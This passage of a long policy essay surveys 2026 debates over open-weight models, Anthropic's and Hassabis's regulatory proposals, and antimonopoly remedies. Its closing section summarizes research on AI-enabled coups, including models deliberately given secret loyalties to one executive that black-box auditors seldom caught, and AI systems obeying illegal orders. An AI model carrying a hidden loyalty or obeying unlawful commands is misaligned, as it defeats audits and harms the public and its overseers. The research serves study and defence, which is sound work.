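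Outsiders can also inspect open models. Konwinski says that medicine and aviation made progress because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for flaws that its developer missed or hid. But a law could give independent researchers similar access to closed models without giving it to everyone. Studying Meta's open model also reveals little about a closed model from OpenAI.

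Finally, rivals may deter abuse, since a company or government is less likely to use AI to dominate others who can resist with their own. Of the four reasons, only deterrence directly supports the claim that nobody could dominate the rest, and it is also the hardest to achieve. A business can avoid lock-in with a model a year behind the best, but deterring an opponent requires AI nearly as strong as the opponent's, which depends on chips as well as weights.

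### Released weights cannot be recalled

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them once they are released. The Nvidia letter concedes this and adds that modified versions are difficult to trace. It replies that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

Their best example is the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to analyze the attack with closed models from commercial providers. This required submitting many real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours when it would usually have taken days, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed in-house.

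The case shows that safeguards can hamper defenders when they most need help, but it is weaker evidence for publishing frontier weights. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, says the problem is that legitimate investigators have no verified way to get past the safeguards. She recommends keeping a vetted model on one's own machines as a backup until providers offer such access. The attacker was a set of OpenAI's own models, so the episode supports distrust of closed developers more than it supports the claim that criminals will get such models anyway.

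That claim is strongest for abilities that are already public. Once anyone could download Kimi K3, an American ban on comparable models would have done little to limit attackers. The claim is weaker for a model more capable than any already available, because someone has to publish the weights first, and defenders can use any delay to repair their systems. Zuckerberg's plan to give the government early access relies on the same reasoning, though he also warns that delaying American releases by even a month could end the country's lead. Forlini reports that Amodei, who did not sign the letter, thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

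Defending against misuse of AI may be easier in software than in biology. A software company can send a fix to every customer, but nobody can repair human bodies that way. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. On biology, he says there are few precedents for judging the risk and that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples emerge, but any adjustment would come too late for model weights already published.

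He also proposes controlling dangerous physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments. Howard likewise suggested securing the machines that print DNA, though he admits that securing all of them would be a big job. These measures would help whether models are open or closed.

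## The reply from AI companies that support safety rules

Opponents of safety rules aim much of their criticism at Anthropic, which sells closed models and campaigns for regulation. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused its co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. By March 2026 Sacks conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). He still objected that developers would need Washington's permission to release a model or sell chips abroad.

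### The exchange of August 2026

A second-hand remark revived the dispute. Gavin Baker, the chief investment officer of Atreides Management, said on the All-In podcast that several people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Kahn reports that Baker saw this as a "maximalist" vision in which only Anthropic and the US government decide who can use very powerful AI. Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, called it "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

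Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense", and an employee, Sholto Douglas, called it "completely false". Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* But he added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it fitted what Amodei says in public.

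According to TechFeed's summary, Baker then said there are two options if AI is dangerous. One is to decide that it is too dangerous to spread and leave it to a few companies and politicians. The other is to decide that it is too dangerous to concentrate and should be spread as widely as possible. He thinks history gives little reason to expect whoever holds absolute power to be benevolent.

Amodei answered on X on August 15, and Sacks wrote nine replies. Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not personally denied the remark. He cited Stigler on regulatory capture and said Anthropic must know how capture works because it had hired several of the Biden administration's AI officials. He called the agency Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. Baker said the argument was over because nearly every major company except Anthropic had signed the open-weights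 letter.

The remark Baker attributes to Amodei is weak evidence. Baker did not name his sources, and even if Amodei did say that one company will dominate, predicting this is different from planning to use the law to make it happen. The number of signatures is also weak evidence, since many of the signatories make money from open models.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei begins by rejecting Baker's two options. He says people in Silicon Valley treat regulation, capture and concentrated power as nearly the same thing, while many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He finds both views too simple because the effect of a rule depends on what it requires. This seems right, since a law that requires a safety test before release can leave any number of companies free to build, sell or publish the models that pass. But somebody has to decide what counts as passing, so Baker's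 worry about politicians remains.

Amodei responds that fair institutions can spread power. He argues that courts can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does. He writes that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people." A judge has to apply known rules, give reasons and accept appeals, so a poor defendant sometimes beats a powerful opponent.

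An AI regulator would start with much less knowledge to work with. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Until there is, officials will have to rely heavily on their own judgment, and Amodei hopes institutions will replace that kind of personal power.

He next argues that AI tends to concentrate power regardless of the law. The organizations that can afford the most chips get the best models, and he thinks open weights only partly change this. If he is right, repealing safety laws would not remove the main cause of concentration, though the laws could still add to it.

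Finally, Amodei says that rules can slow the leaders and spare their challengers. He cites the exemptions for smaller developers in California's SB 53 and SB 1047, and says Anthropic has asked for stricter tests of frontier models than of weaker ones. He adds that Anthropic's preferred version of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter would slow only the very best models, which would hurt frontier companies' business and help challengers, including developers of open models.

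These last two claims are in some tension. If the cost of chips keeps nearly everyone away from the frontier, an exemption from safety duties gives a small company little chance of reaching it. The exemption would mostly help large challengers that already have the chips and are a few months behind.

Baker had also complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI. Amodei blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in which people expect both companies and governments to cheat them, as Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He thought it fairer to criticize AI companies, including his own, for not yet delivering the benefits they promised.

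### The June proposal for mandatory testing

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already compared frontier models to airplanes and said that outside experts should test them and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that are unsafe. Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for laws requiring disclosure. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have required a lot of useless work. He also makes a point that opponents of regulation could use, which is that with a rigid list of requirements, 95% of the effort can easily go to things that turn out to matter very little. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy.

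The company's detailed plan, published at the same time, would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic 2026). The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial test excludes most small companies. Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the first three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

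The plan offers legislators several ways to stop a dangerous model. In one, a government agency could act if a developer failed to publish its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

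Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency. Legislators could require it to seek penalties in court instead of imposing them itself, forbid it to act on its own opinion of a model's risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike. To keep companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. These limits address part of Sacks's complaint about a permission system, but court cases would slow the agency down, and because it could not act on its own judgment, it would depend on the evaluators to notice a danger.

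Suppose that compliance costs $10 million a year. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million would be exempt and pay nothing. If its revenue grew to $600 million, compliance would take about 1.7% of that. For Anthropic, which Kahn says had revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August, the share would be about 0.015%. So the exemption protects small companies, but among the companies the plan covers, the newest would spend the largest share of their revenue on compliance.

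In his essay, Amodei also worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and mentions the East India Company as a firm that became something like a state. He proposes giving anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. For companies, he recommends stronger internal checks, such as the independent trust that Anthropic set up to hold it to its mission.

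### Anthropic's position on open weights

After OpenAI and Google signed the open-weights letter, Anthropic was alone in defending the closed business model that all three depend on, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, also signed.

Amodei responded on July 27 in a statement published by Anthropic, which he said had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build better AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He also fears that people will use open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but he doubts that banning American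 businesses from using Chinese models would help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He supports three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agrees with the letter that open weights increase competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he expects defense to take years even in the best case. He wants the risks of open models to be tested rather than assumed.

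The July statement is stricter than the June plan in one respect. Under the June plan, a company with modest revenue and research spending could publish a dangerous model without any of the new duties, though Anthropic said a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later. A rule for "all sufficiently capable models" would close that safety gap by covering such a company, but it would give small challengers less of the advantage that Amodei says Anthropic tries to build into its proposals.

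### How testing could burden open models

A rule can apply equally to open and closed models and still be harder for open ones to satisfy. Under Anthropic's June plan, evaluators would consider a model's safeguards. A closed model might pass because its developer monitors users and refuses dangerous requests, while an equally capable open model might fail because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. The different results could reflect a real difference in danger, but developers of open models would still find it harder to pass.

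The plan's other duties also suit closed developers better. The plan would require covered companies to protect their weights from theft, but does not explain how this applies to weights a company intends to publish. A closed developer can obey an order to restrict a model already in use, but an open developer can't, so its only safe course is to be sure of the model before release. Amodei replies that researchers may find ways to make open models safer, and he points to work on training methods by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

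Critics make the cost argument more strongly. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for generic drugmakers. He says only rich companies could afford the tests and that a ten-person startup could not manage the paperwork. The startup he describes would almost certainly be exempt under the June plan. His claim that businesses would end up renting models from companies like Anthropic is more convincing, because a large developer's decision not to release its weights affects everyone who would have built on them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle, but easier for a rich frontier company to absorb than for a small open-source team.

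The government might avoid this problem by leaving open models out of its tests. Benzinga mentions reports from August that the White House had told AI companies its planned tests would exempt open-weight models. Amodei, who supported the plan as he understood it, described it as including open models close to the frontier.

### Hassabis's standards body

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees the brokerage firms that fund it and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas (2026) had suggested the idea in April. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas's article on the legal site Lawfare, says Google adopted it in June.

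In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the new body get most of its money from the industry and that its board include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would set benchmarks and treat any model that reached them as a frontier model, whether open or closed and regardless of origin. Weaker models would be exempt. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough.

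Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that Amodei would give a federal agency the power to block releases from the first day, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews. Hassabis said from the start that the voluntary standards would become mandatory if they worked. Amodei has nevertheless said he supports Hassabis's ideas. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft, Block and Box did too. Even Sacks saw merit in the plan and preferred it to direct government regulation. But by August 21, as Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports, he was calling the plan a "Trojan horse" because voluntary standards could become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage.

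Industry funding creates a risk of regulatory capture. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. There are also doubts about FINRA's enforcement. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labeled none, although the consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

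These examples show a regulator being too lenient with the firms that fund it, while Sacks and Miller fear one that is too strict with everyone else. A regulator could do both, since a body that depends on the largest companies might excuse their failures and still write tests that suit closed models. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that self-regulatory bodies can shut firms out of a market, and that federal agencies have gradually taken more control over these bodies. Hassabis's proposed seats for open-source representatives are a partial safeguard, but he would also have the frontier companies help develop the first tests.

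Under Nguyen and colleagues' proposal, money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. Companies would also commit funding and access to their models for several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This would reduce the companies' influence over the rules if someone else supplied the money. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organization, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wants independent audits and a clear timetable for making the reviews mandatory.

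### What a commercial interest can prove

Anthropic would profit if the law discouraged open models. The Next Web calls the company's position coherent and also "extremely convenient." This financial interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims, because people with money at stake tend to notice the evidence that suits them and may leave out the rest, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is false. For example, nobody can take back model weights once they are published, and that would still be true if Anthropic gave all its models away.

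A claim needs more checking when listeners have to take more of it on trust. Anyone can read Anthropic's proposed thresholds and see that they cover Anthropic and exempt small startups. Anthropic's account of what its unreleased models can do requires more trust, and so does a16z's account of what its startups tell it about compliance costs. To check these accounts, outsiders would need test results or cost figures, preferably from someone without a stake in the answer.

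Readers can also consider what a speaker would gain from each part of a proposal. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, though he admitted it would have protected American AI companies, which is some evidence that he isn't simply protecting his business. But two of the three measures he prefers, on chips and distillation, would hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic has a direct interest in the distillation measure, because the White House has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling one of Anthropic's models. The measures may still be right, and his argument about military power doesn't depend on who profits.

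Warnings about concentration from Baker, Sacks and Nvidia also need checking, because Baker and Sacks are investors and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Some of these warnings hold up. Whatever Sacks's investments, his prediction that voluntary testing could become mandatory is correct by Hassabis's own account. Sacks's claim that Anthropic uses fear as a commercial strategy is much harder to verify. Albergotti, who has covered the industry for years, thinks Amodei and Clark are sincere, but a sincere executive can still propose a rule that happens to favor his own company.

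## Anti-monopoly advocates who want more regulation

Anti-monopoly advocates agree with a16z and Sacks that too few companies control AI, but conclude that the government should regulate those companies more. They don't take Anthropic's side either. In *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, counts Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the powerful corporations that lead AI.

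Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the legal argument at length in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Nvidia appeared to have between 80% and 95% of the market for the graphics chips used in AI, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. The paper was published before California, New York or Illinois enacted a frontier safety law, so those laws can't have caused this concentration.

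A company that dominates one layer can use its position against companies in the layers above. For example, a cloud company that also sells its own AI model can charge rival developers more for computing, or serve them last when chips are scarce. In a talk called *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, said that cloud companies already favor businesses they have invested in over other startups. Venture capitalists may then avoid any market that a dominant company could take over. Midha blamed vague liability for scaring investors away from startups, but fear of a giant competitor can also keep them away.

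The evidence of concentration is weakest for models. ICLE, a law and economics center skeptical of aggressive antitrust, points out in *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* that the most visible leader in consumer AI is OpenAI, not one of the older technology giants. Sitaraman accepts in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the model layer is more competitive than chips or cloud computing, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched American models with a fraction of the resources.

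Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts revenue or use. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends “Net Neutrality for AI”* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take nearly 90% of the revenue from selling other software companies access to models. Even if the three shared that revenue equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would be about 2,600, which US agencies would call highly concentrated. Akimitsu's figure of 1,150 measured the use of frontier models. Both figures could be right if many people use models that earn their developers little.

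### The Vanderbilt agenda for small companies

In February 2026 Ramzanali published a seven-part policy agenda for Little Tech, which the accelerator lists on its *Competition Policy* page. He uses a16z's term for startups but rejects the "assumption that government inaction is the best policy" for them. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Outlines Bipartisan Policy Agenda to Empower “Little Tech”* says the agenda grew out of a 17-person roundtable that included conservatives, progressives, startups and venture capital firms.

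Ramzanali's first two measures target the largest companies. New laws would stop dominant platforms from favoring their own products or entering businesses that give them a conflict of interest. The laws would also require these platforms to make it easier for users to leave. Federal and state officials would continue to bring antitrust cases under existing law.

Other measures would use public money to expand shared computing projects for researchers and startups, such as Empire AI in New York and CalCompute in California, and to buy software in ways that don't tie governments to one supplier. Ramzanali also wants the Trump administration to continue its support for open models and legislators to avoid rules that ignore the differences between open and closed ones, a position he shares with a16z.

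The last two measures would help people leave large companies. States or Congress would ban noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining or starting a competitor. "Freedom-to-create" laws would prevent employers from claiming inventions that employees make outside working hours and without company equipment. An engineer at a large AI company could then develop an idea at home and leave to sell it.

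Ramzanali chose policies with broad support, which makes the agenda easier to enact but doesn't show how much it would achieve. For example, a ban on noncompetes helps a founder leave Google, but the founder still has to pay for chips.

In a separate report, Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan propose "AI neutrality", modeled on the rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. It would bar companies that sell access to their models from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. Their main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool used Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy it. Windsurf is a good example of a startup harmed by a supplier rather than a regulator. But the rule might not have helped, since Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its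 main rival was not similar to its other customers.

### Tools from railroads and telephones

Narechania and Sitaraman take most of their tools from the laws that governed earlier networks and utilities.

Structural separation keeps a company out of certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying goods produced by companies they had a stake in, so that they had no reason to favor their own freight. A similar law for AI could let Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing but not models. In *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of the industry, suggests that the law might also prevent chip designers from investing in AI developers. Separation is easy to enforce because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. But it gives up whatever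 a combined company does better, which is why Narechania and Sitaraman would not yet separate chips from cloud computing.

A nondiscrimination duty lets a company keep both businesses but makes it treat rivals as it treats itself. Regulators used to require railroads and telephone companies to publish their prices and charge everyone the same. A cloud company under such a duty would have to offer a competing model developer the same price its own model team pays. The duty is harder to police, since regulators have to audit the company's conduct and its customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

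Interoperability rules help customers switch providers. When telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers, changing companies became much easier. If AI companies had to accept requests in a common format, a business could replace an OpenAI model with a Google one without rewriting its software.

Finally, the government can provide computing itself. Japan, for example, planned a public supercomputer to offer cloud services to AI companies. A public service gives customers an alternative if private companies raise their prices. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that the planned National AI Research Resource in the United States could instead spend public money on computing from the same few cloud companies and strengthen them further.

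They prefer rules set in advance because antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time. The Supreme Court has also made such cases hard to win. A plaintiff who accuses a company of selling below cost to destroy a competitor must show that the company could later recover its losses. In 2009 the Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell wholesale internet lines to its rivals, and so could not be liable for leaving them too little margin to compete. Waiting also gives companies time to grow more powerful, which makes them better able to block regulation.

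One objection, suggested by Stigler's work, is that an agency that sets terms for cloud computing could come to protect the existing cloud companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated a network industry, kept out new airlines. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that rules for cloud computing can create barriers to entry, but think they are worthwhile where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A simple ban on owning two businesses probably carries less of this risk than price regulation, which requires officials to make many more decisions that companies could influence.

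### How this differs from deregulation

Deregulation helps a startup by removing its legal duties, but it usually removes the same duties from the startup's largest competitors. Structural remedies put new duties only on the largest companies. Someone who wants to help startups could support both, but only structural remedies restrict what dominant companies can do to startups.

a16z has supported some of the remedies that anti-monopoly advocates want, as its roadmap and Perault (2025), in *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure*, show:

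| Remedy | a16z's position |
|---|---|
| Public computing and data | Supports them, with vouchers for commercial cloud services |
| Government contracts for startups | Wants simpler procedures |
| Open models | Opposes regulatory barriers to them |
| Antitrust law | Wants existing law to apply to AI, but objects when regulators stop large companies from buying startups |
| Separation, nondiscrimination and interoperability rules | Does not request them |
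| Ban on noncompete agreements | Does not request it |

Apart from enforcing existing law, the measures a16z supports mostly cost taxpayers money or relieve companies of duties, while the ones it leaves out would impose duties on large companies. Its vouchers for commercial computing would also send some of the taxpayers' money to large companies, since startups are likely to spend them with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

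Perault nevertheless concedes that the cost of computing and data threatens to concentrate AI innovation "in the hands of those who can afford the infrastructure." Amodei makes much the same argument about chips.

Support for a bill in Congress shows more directly who favors restrictions on large companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act would cover platforms with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue that reach at least 34% of American households or monthly users. The bill would bar these platforms from unfairly favoring their own products, using a business customer's private data to copy that business, or blocking customers from moving their data elsewhere.

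Y Combinator, which also invests in startups, endorsed the bill, as did Replit. a16z is not on the committee's list of supporters, though that doesn't prove it opposes the bill. The trade association NetChoice and the think tank R Street oppose it. Both also tried to undermine President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*. In R Street's *Reintroduced American Innovation and Choice Online Act would harm consumers*, Josh Withrow says the bill condemns product combinations that make phones and search engines more convenient. NetChoice's *AICOA Falls to Further Irrelevance in the Age of AI* dismisses the bill as a failed one that its sponsors keep reintroducing. ITIF's *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) compares the bill to a European law that, according to the letter,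 burdens American companies and harms businesses of all sizes.

These opponents may be right about the bill. But an organization that opposes both safety rules and limits on dominant platforms is defending a general preference for less regulation, and concern about concentration explains at most part of its position.

The bill would do little about the AI developers themselves. Anthropic's revenue in August was far below the bill's threshold, and the bill gives officials no power to dictate how companies develop AI. Someone could therefore support it and still oppose every AI safety bill.

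### What they hold against safety advocates

Anti-monopoly advocates and their allies complain that safety advocates have relied too much on companies to govern themselves. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute says most efforts in the name of safety have been voluntary and led by industry. It cites the American and British AI safety institutes, which developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Scale AI. It argues that concern about human extinction ended up bringing governments closer to the industry.

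Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, also distrusts coverage thresholds. She says in *What Normal Americans, Not AI Companies, Want for AI* that when OpenAI asks for regulation, it specifies artificial general intelligence or models above some threshold, which leaves out everything it already sells. On this view, companies support narrow rules to prevent broader ones. a16z objects to the same thresholds because it expects them to cover too many companies. Both could be right about different laws, since a law that covers few models today may cover many later.

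Some go further and distrust the companies' own safety proposals. Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

The complaint about self-governance was stronger when most safety commitments were voluntary. Three states have since passed binding laws, and Anthropic now asks for mandatory tests. The complaint still applies to the first, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, and many safety advocates share the complaint. In Transformer, a member of the safety community argues that safety advocates and critics focused on present harms both want mandatory evaluations, and should unite against the technology companies lobbying to avoid them.

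### Why a smaller company can still build a dangerous model

Safety advocates reply that breaking up a company doesn't make its models safe. If a court separated Google's cloud business from its AI laboratory, the laboratory's models would be as capable of helping someone make a biological weapon as they were before. Separation might remove Google's power to favor its own model, but someone would still have to test that model.

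Competition can even make the problem worse. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that commercial pressure could start a race to the bottom on safety. An article on Lawfare quotes the AI researcher Amanda Askell and others, who call this a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the rest. Having more developers can also raise the risk of an accident. If each of three developers independently had a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 6%, compared with about 18% for ten developers.

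Competition improves some kinds of safety. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that customers who can choose between products may get more accurate, less biased ones and better privacy protection. But competition works best when the defect harms the customer. Most victims of an engineered disease would not be customers of the company whose model helped create it, so customers have much less reason to pay for prevention.

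None of this refutes the case for structural remedies. Narechania and Sitaraman say they don't aim to address every problem with AI, and a government can separate companies and test their models at the same time. They also suggest that regulators could use the concentrated layers to stop dangerous users, for example by requiring a license to use powerful models or cloud services, though they admit this could raise barriers to entry. Sitaraman adds that powerful companies try to prevent regulation, so limiting their power might make safety laws easier to pass.

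Safety rules and neutrality rules can conflict over access. A closed developer prevents misuse mainly by refusing customers, and a neutrality rule restricts its ability to do that. Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid only unreasonable discrimination, and a developer could reasonably cut off someone who was trying to make a weapon. But a developer could also call a competitor dangerous as an excuse to cut it off, so a regulator or court would need to see the evidence behind the refusal.

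## Safety researchers who fear concentrated power

A small group of AI safety researchers worries that a few people could use AI to take over a country, or could come to make its important decisions without formally taking over. Anti-monopoly advocates, by contrast, mostly worry about companies that overcharge customers or shut out rivals. The safety researchers agree with industry that it is dangerous for a few people to control AI, but they think the heads of AI companies are among those most likely to abuse that control.

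*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of safety researchers' fear of concentrated power. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by using AI in place of the people it would otherwise need.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Today a coup needs soldiers to obey and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. But it doesn't need most of the army. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a small force can capture the radio stations, announce that it has won, and succeed if nobody visibly objects. Davidson thinks that if robots replaced the soldiers, a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10% of the robots, provided the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

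The coup report is about AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It cites an estimate that the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 to perform 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. The range is wide and the efficiency is an assumption, but even a million expert workers would be a lot for one executive to command.

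One of the three risk factors Davidson and colleagues describe is that AI systems may openly obey whoever leads an institution. Suppose that, during a crisis with a rival power, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander in chief, so the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without settling which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, some of them carry it out. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. A better rule is hard to write because, in a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what the law requires.

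Another risk factor is secret loyalty. A chief executive might replace the company's researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successors, and the army might eventually use one of them. The plan depends on replacing the researchers because they might notice and tell someone. The coup report concedes that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to make a prominent model secretly loyal without being detected. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes later experiments on models that researchers had deliberately given secret loyalties. Auditors who could only question a model seldom detected the loyalty, while checks of its training data worked much better.

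The last risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Rising costs could reduce the number of frontier developers, or a government could merge them into one project. A company whose AI took over its research might also pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after research was fully automated would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Access could also narrow inside the company if safety restrictions kept the strongest capabilities from the public and most employees, while the chief executive demanded an unrestricted version for himself.

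This is close to Howard's argument that restricting access for safety widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. The coup report even lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors as one way a leading company could extend its lead. But it also suggests the gap might stay small, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so poorer developers can often match a frontier model one or two years later. The release of Kimi K3 fits that pattern. A one-year delay would matter much more, however, if AI research sped up as Davidson thinks it might.

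On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might require two uncertain steps, each with a chance of perhaps 40%, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a company or the government could attempt one. He also gives roughly 10% to a takeover by AI itself, so the estimate mainly shows that he takes the two dangers about equally seriously.

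*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. The coup report's explanation is that AI replaces the people who could refuse. The report is less convincing on how likely governments are to hand over weapons and offices without adequate safeguards, because its evidence on that point is mostly invented scenarios and general claims about military competition.

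### Wealth and public understanding

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. The profile covers power grabs like those above and describes two other ways a very small group could come to make nearly all important decisions.

One route to concentrated power is economic. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI could become rich enough to buy influence over governments or ignore them. If it started with 1% of the world's output and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce roughly half the total after about 12 years, perhaps without breaking any law. The profile calls this route speculative, and competitors or tax collectors would have many chances to interrupt it.

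The other route is to interfere with the public's ability to understand what is happening. In the profile's scenario, an American president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. Official economic models, which run on one company's AI, predict that the country will collapse and China will overtake it if the merger is blocked. Citizens ask their AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies, and are told that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal fails. According to the profile, researchers have studied this route least, and nobody yet knows how persuasive such systems will be.

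The routes can reinforce each other, since wealth buys influence over information and a confused public is less able to resist. None of them requires the end of elections. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar discussed a future in which Americans vote for whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

### The intelligence curse

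Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that even a government that came to power legally might neglect its people if it no longer needed their work. They say states and companies invest in people for two reasons: people produce taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that wants more revenue therefore has reason to build schools. If AI does nearly all the work, educating workers brings in no revenue, and the first reason to invest in them disappears.

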